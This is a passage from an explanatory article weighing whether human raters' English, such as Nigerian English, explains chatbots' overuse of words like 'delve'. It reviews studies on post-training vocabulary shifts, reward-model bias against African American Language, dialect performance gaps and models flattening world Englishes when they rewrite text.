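The study's design does rule out two other explanations. Length cannot explain the preference, since the two sets of abstracts averaged 105 and 104 words. A company's written guidelines cannot explain it either, because participants only had to say which text they preferred. Participants may still have been responding to formality, since candidate words such as "underscore" and "necessitate" are typical of the formal English that schools teach. Juzek and Ward also mention that raters tend to be young, and that rushed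 raters may treat certain words as a quick sign of quality instead of reading closely, either of which could be true of raters anywhere.

### How far training could amplify it

Post-training changes a chatbot's vocabulary. In Juzek and Ward's comparison, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Of the 814 words that Llama used significantly more after post-training, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human authors' endings to the abstracts.

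The ratings explain this increase poorly. With the formula and penalty from the invented example, a win rate of 52.4% would multiply the odds of using a phrase by about 2.6. A much weaker penalty could produce an eightyfold increase, so the gap alone doesn't rule out raters as the cause. But participants chose the abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest rise, only 46.6% of the time, so if anything they slightly disliked it. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out as typical of chatbots.

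Post-training also involves more than ratings. Companies usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other chatbots may have written. They then use preference data. Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback is the only known cause of overuse of particular words, but the two versions of Llama they compared differed in both steps.

The table of "delve" counts gives Hern's case little support. Llama 2, which Nigerians may have rated, used the word about eight times as often after post-training as before. Llama 3.1, which Chooi thinks Nigerians did not rate, increased its use sixfold and ended up using the word more often than Llama 2 did. Chooi considers the counts too small to be conclusive. ChatGPT's vocabulary has also shifted quickly. "Delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, while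 "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted against "delve". A national dialect is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, although the pool of raters could have.

Chooi also compared the models' overall style by measuring how closely each model's word pairs resembled those of Nigerian English and of American English. Before post-training, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards the Nigerian text and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also favoured "it is" over "it's", and Chooi connects this with Nigerian schools, where formal English is a mark of education.

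This is the most direct evidence that raters' English leaves a trace in chatbot output, but formality can explain it without any Nigerian influence. The Nigerian corpus contained only written text, while the word pairs typical of both the American sample and Llama 3.1 include "do you", "I was" and "and then", which look more typical of conversation or storytelling than of American English. A model that became more formal would therefore seem to become more Nigerian. Chooi replies that if post-training generally made models formal, Llama 3.1 should have moved the same way. This assumes that Meta had the same aims for both models, but it may have asked for a chattier assistant the second time, and it could also have changed the example answers.

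A stronger test of Nigerian influence would look for expressions that are common in Nigeria and rare elsewhere. "Delve" is an ordinary word in formal standard English, so a preference for it could come from almost any country where English is taught strictly.

### Reward models and the standard variety

Raters could also push a chatbot towards the standard variety. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this with African American Language, which earlier research usually called African American Vernacular English. They took 1,843 prompts from an existing test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. A program then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that African American speakers and linguistics students had checked.

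They gave both versions to 17 reward models and measured how often each model scored the better answer higher. All 17 did worse on the African American versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer giving the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

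All 17 reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in African American Language. The gaps ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, the largest being about twice the accent bias in the hiring studies. Mainstream answers scored higher even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training a chatbot with these models would reward it for answering such users in mainstream English.

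The automatic rewriting may have inflated these gaps. The people who checked the spelling rules rated the resulting text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and a reward model might mark down awkward writing in any dialect. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. On these pairs, six models gave mainstream English higher scores, nine gave African American Language higher scores and two showed no reliable difference. The pairs came mostly from Twitter and had no prompt, so they are unlike what a reward model normally scores. On a separate measure of how strongly each text resembled African American Language, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more. Overall, the lower accuracy is fairly well supported, but a general bias against the dialect is less certain.

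Even if the bias were certain, raters might not have caused it. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the data used to train reward models, so the models may have had too few examples to score it well. Some of the ratings also didn't come from people. Tulu 2 DPO, one of the 17 models, learned from ratings by GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues (2026), cited in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), report that side-by-side comparison amplifies dialect bias in language models, and most preference data are made that way.

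Users may not want the opposite bias either. Mire and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard American English. A reward model that favours standard English might therefore match some of these users' preferences, although nobody consulted them.

### Dialects before and after post-training

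Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tracked which speakers benefit from each stage of post-training in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians, in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious hints. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model for the word.

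Before post-training, the models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, whichever dialect the players spoke. Afterwards they did better with all three dialects, but improved most with American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which in one model, OpenChat, raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Later preference training had much less effect.

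This result counts against blaming raters for either dialect gaps or "delve", because example answers can have large effects before a chatbot is trained on anyone's preferences. In addition, three of the four chatbots in the study had learned from GPT-4's ratings, not people's. The game measured how well models understood dialects, not the English they write.

Ryan and colleagues also found that a reward model does not always pass its bias on to the chatbot trained with it. The Starling reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). The chatbot trained with it did not share this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the model it started from. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training changes little on subjects that its prompts don't cover. Every answer involves word choice, though, so a reward model's preference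 for certain words has many more chances to influence a chatbot than its preference for certain countries.

Later studies have looked at the English that models produce. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) observe that current models understand many dialects but answer in standard, American-leaning English. They trained three open models further on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from 18 national varieties of English, then applied fine-tuning and preference training. In some versions, every preference pair favoured an answer in Australian, Indian or Northern British English over the same answer in standard English.

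The extra text and the fine-tuning accounted for most of the change in how well the models handled dialect in tests, while preference training visibly changed how they wrote. Two human judges for each dialect found the output of models trained for that dialect more dialectal than the output of models trained more broadly. Preference data can therefore shift a chatbot's English when they favour one variety in every comparison, which is a much stronger preference than one that wins 52.4% of them.

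Chatbots also shift text towards standard English when they edit it. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that language models erased 10.26% of cultural markers when they rewrote text in varieties of English from around the world. Features that express politeness were especially likely to be lost. Telling the models to preserve the markers reduced the loss by 29%, so part of the loss comes from default behaviour that instructions can change. The experiment does not show which stage of training created that default.

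Users' own English can also affect the answers they get. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on more than 12,000 prompts written by 124 people. On questions with one correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers of English and 93% for others. When it had to judge the rating a food review was meant to convey, it scored 84% for non-native writers and 77% for native speakers. The models often took native speakers' reviews to be more positive than the writers intended. The gaps are small and the models are now more than two years old, but a simple bias towards native English would not produce gaps in both directions.

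### Data that would decide the question

Researchers could also use the test for familiar wording, in which different language groups compare otherwise identical answers, to compare "delves into" with "examines". Raters from Lagos, Manila and Ohio would judge the same pairs, half of each group under time pressure, and researchers would record each rater's age, first language and schooling in English. If Nigerian English matters, the Lagos raters should favour "delves into" more than the Ohio raters do. If raters use impressive words as a shortcut, every group should favour it, and the rushed raters should favour it most. The pairs should also include regional expressions that are not especially formal, because a preference for formal English could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for one's own variety.

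The experiment would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that chooses a word 52.4% of the time from one that chooses it 50% of the time. In practice it would need more, because ratings by the same person tend to be similar.

Even a clear difference between groups would not prove that the difference reaches the chatbot. Chooi proposes training identical fine-tuned models, each on preference data from a different English-speaking population. Counting the same words before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after preference training would show at which stage they became more common.

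Companies could answer part of the question without a new experiment. They already have records of raters' choices and the guidelines used at the time, and they presumably know which ratings came from other models. They would still need to ask raters for their first language in a way that gives a Nigerian working through a Canadian account no reason to lie.
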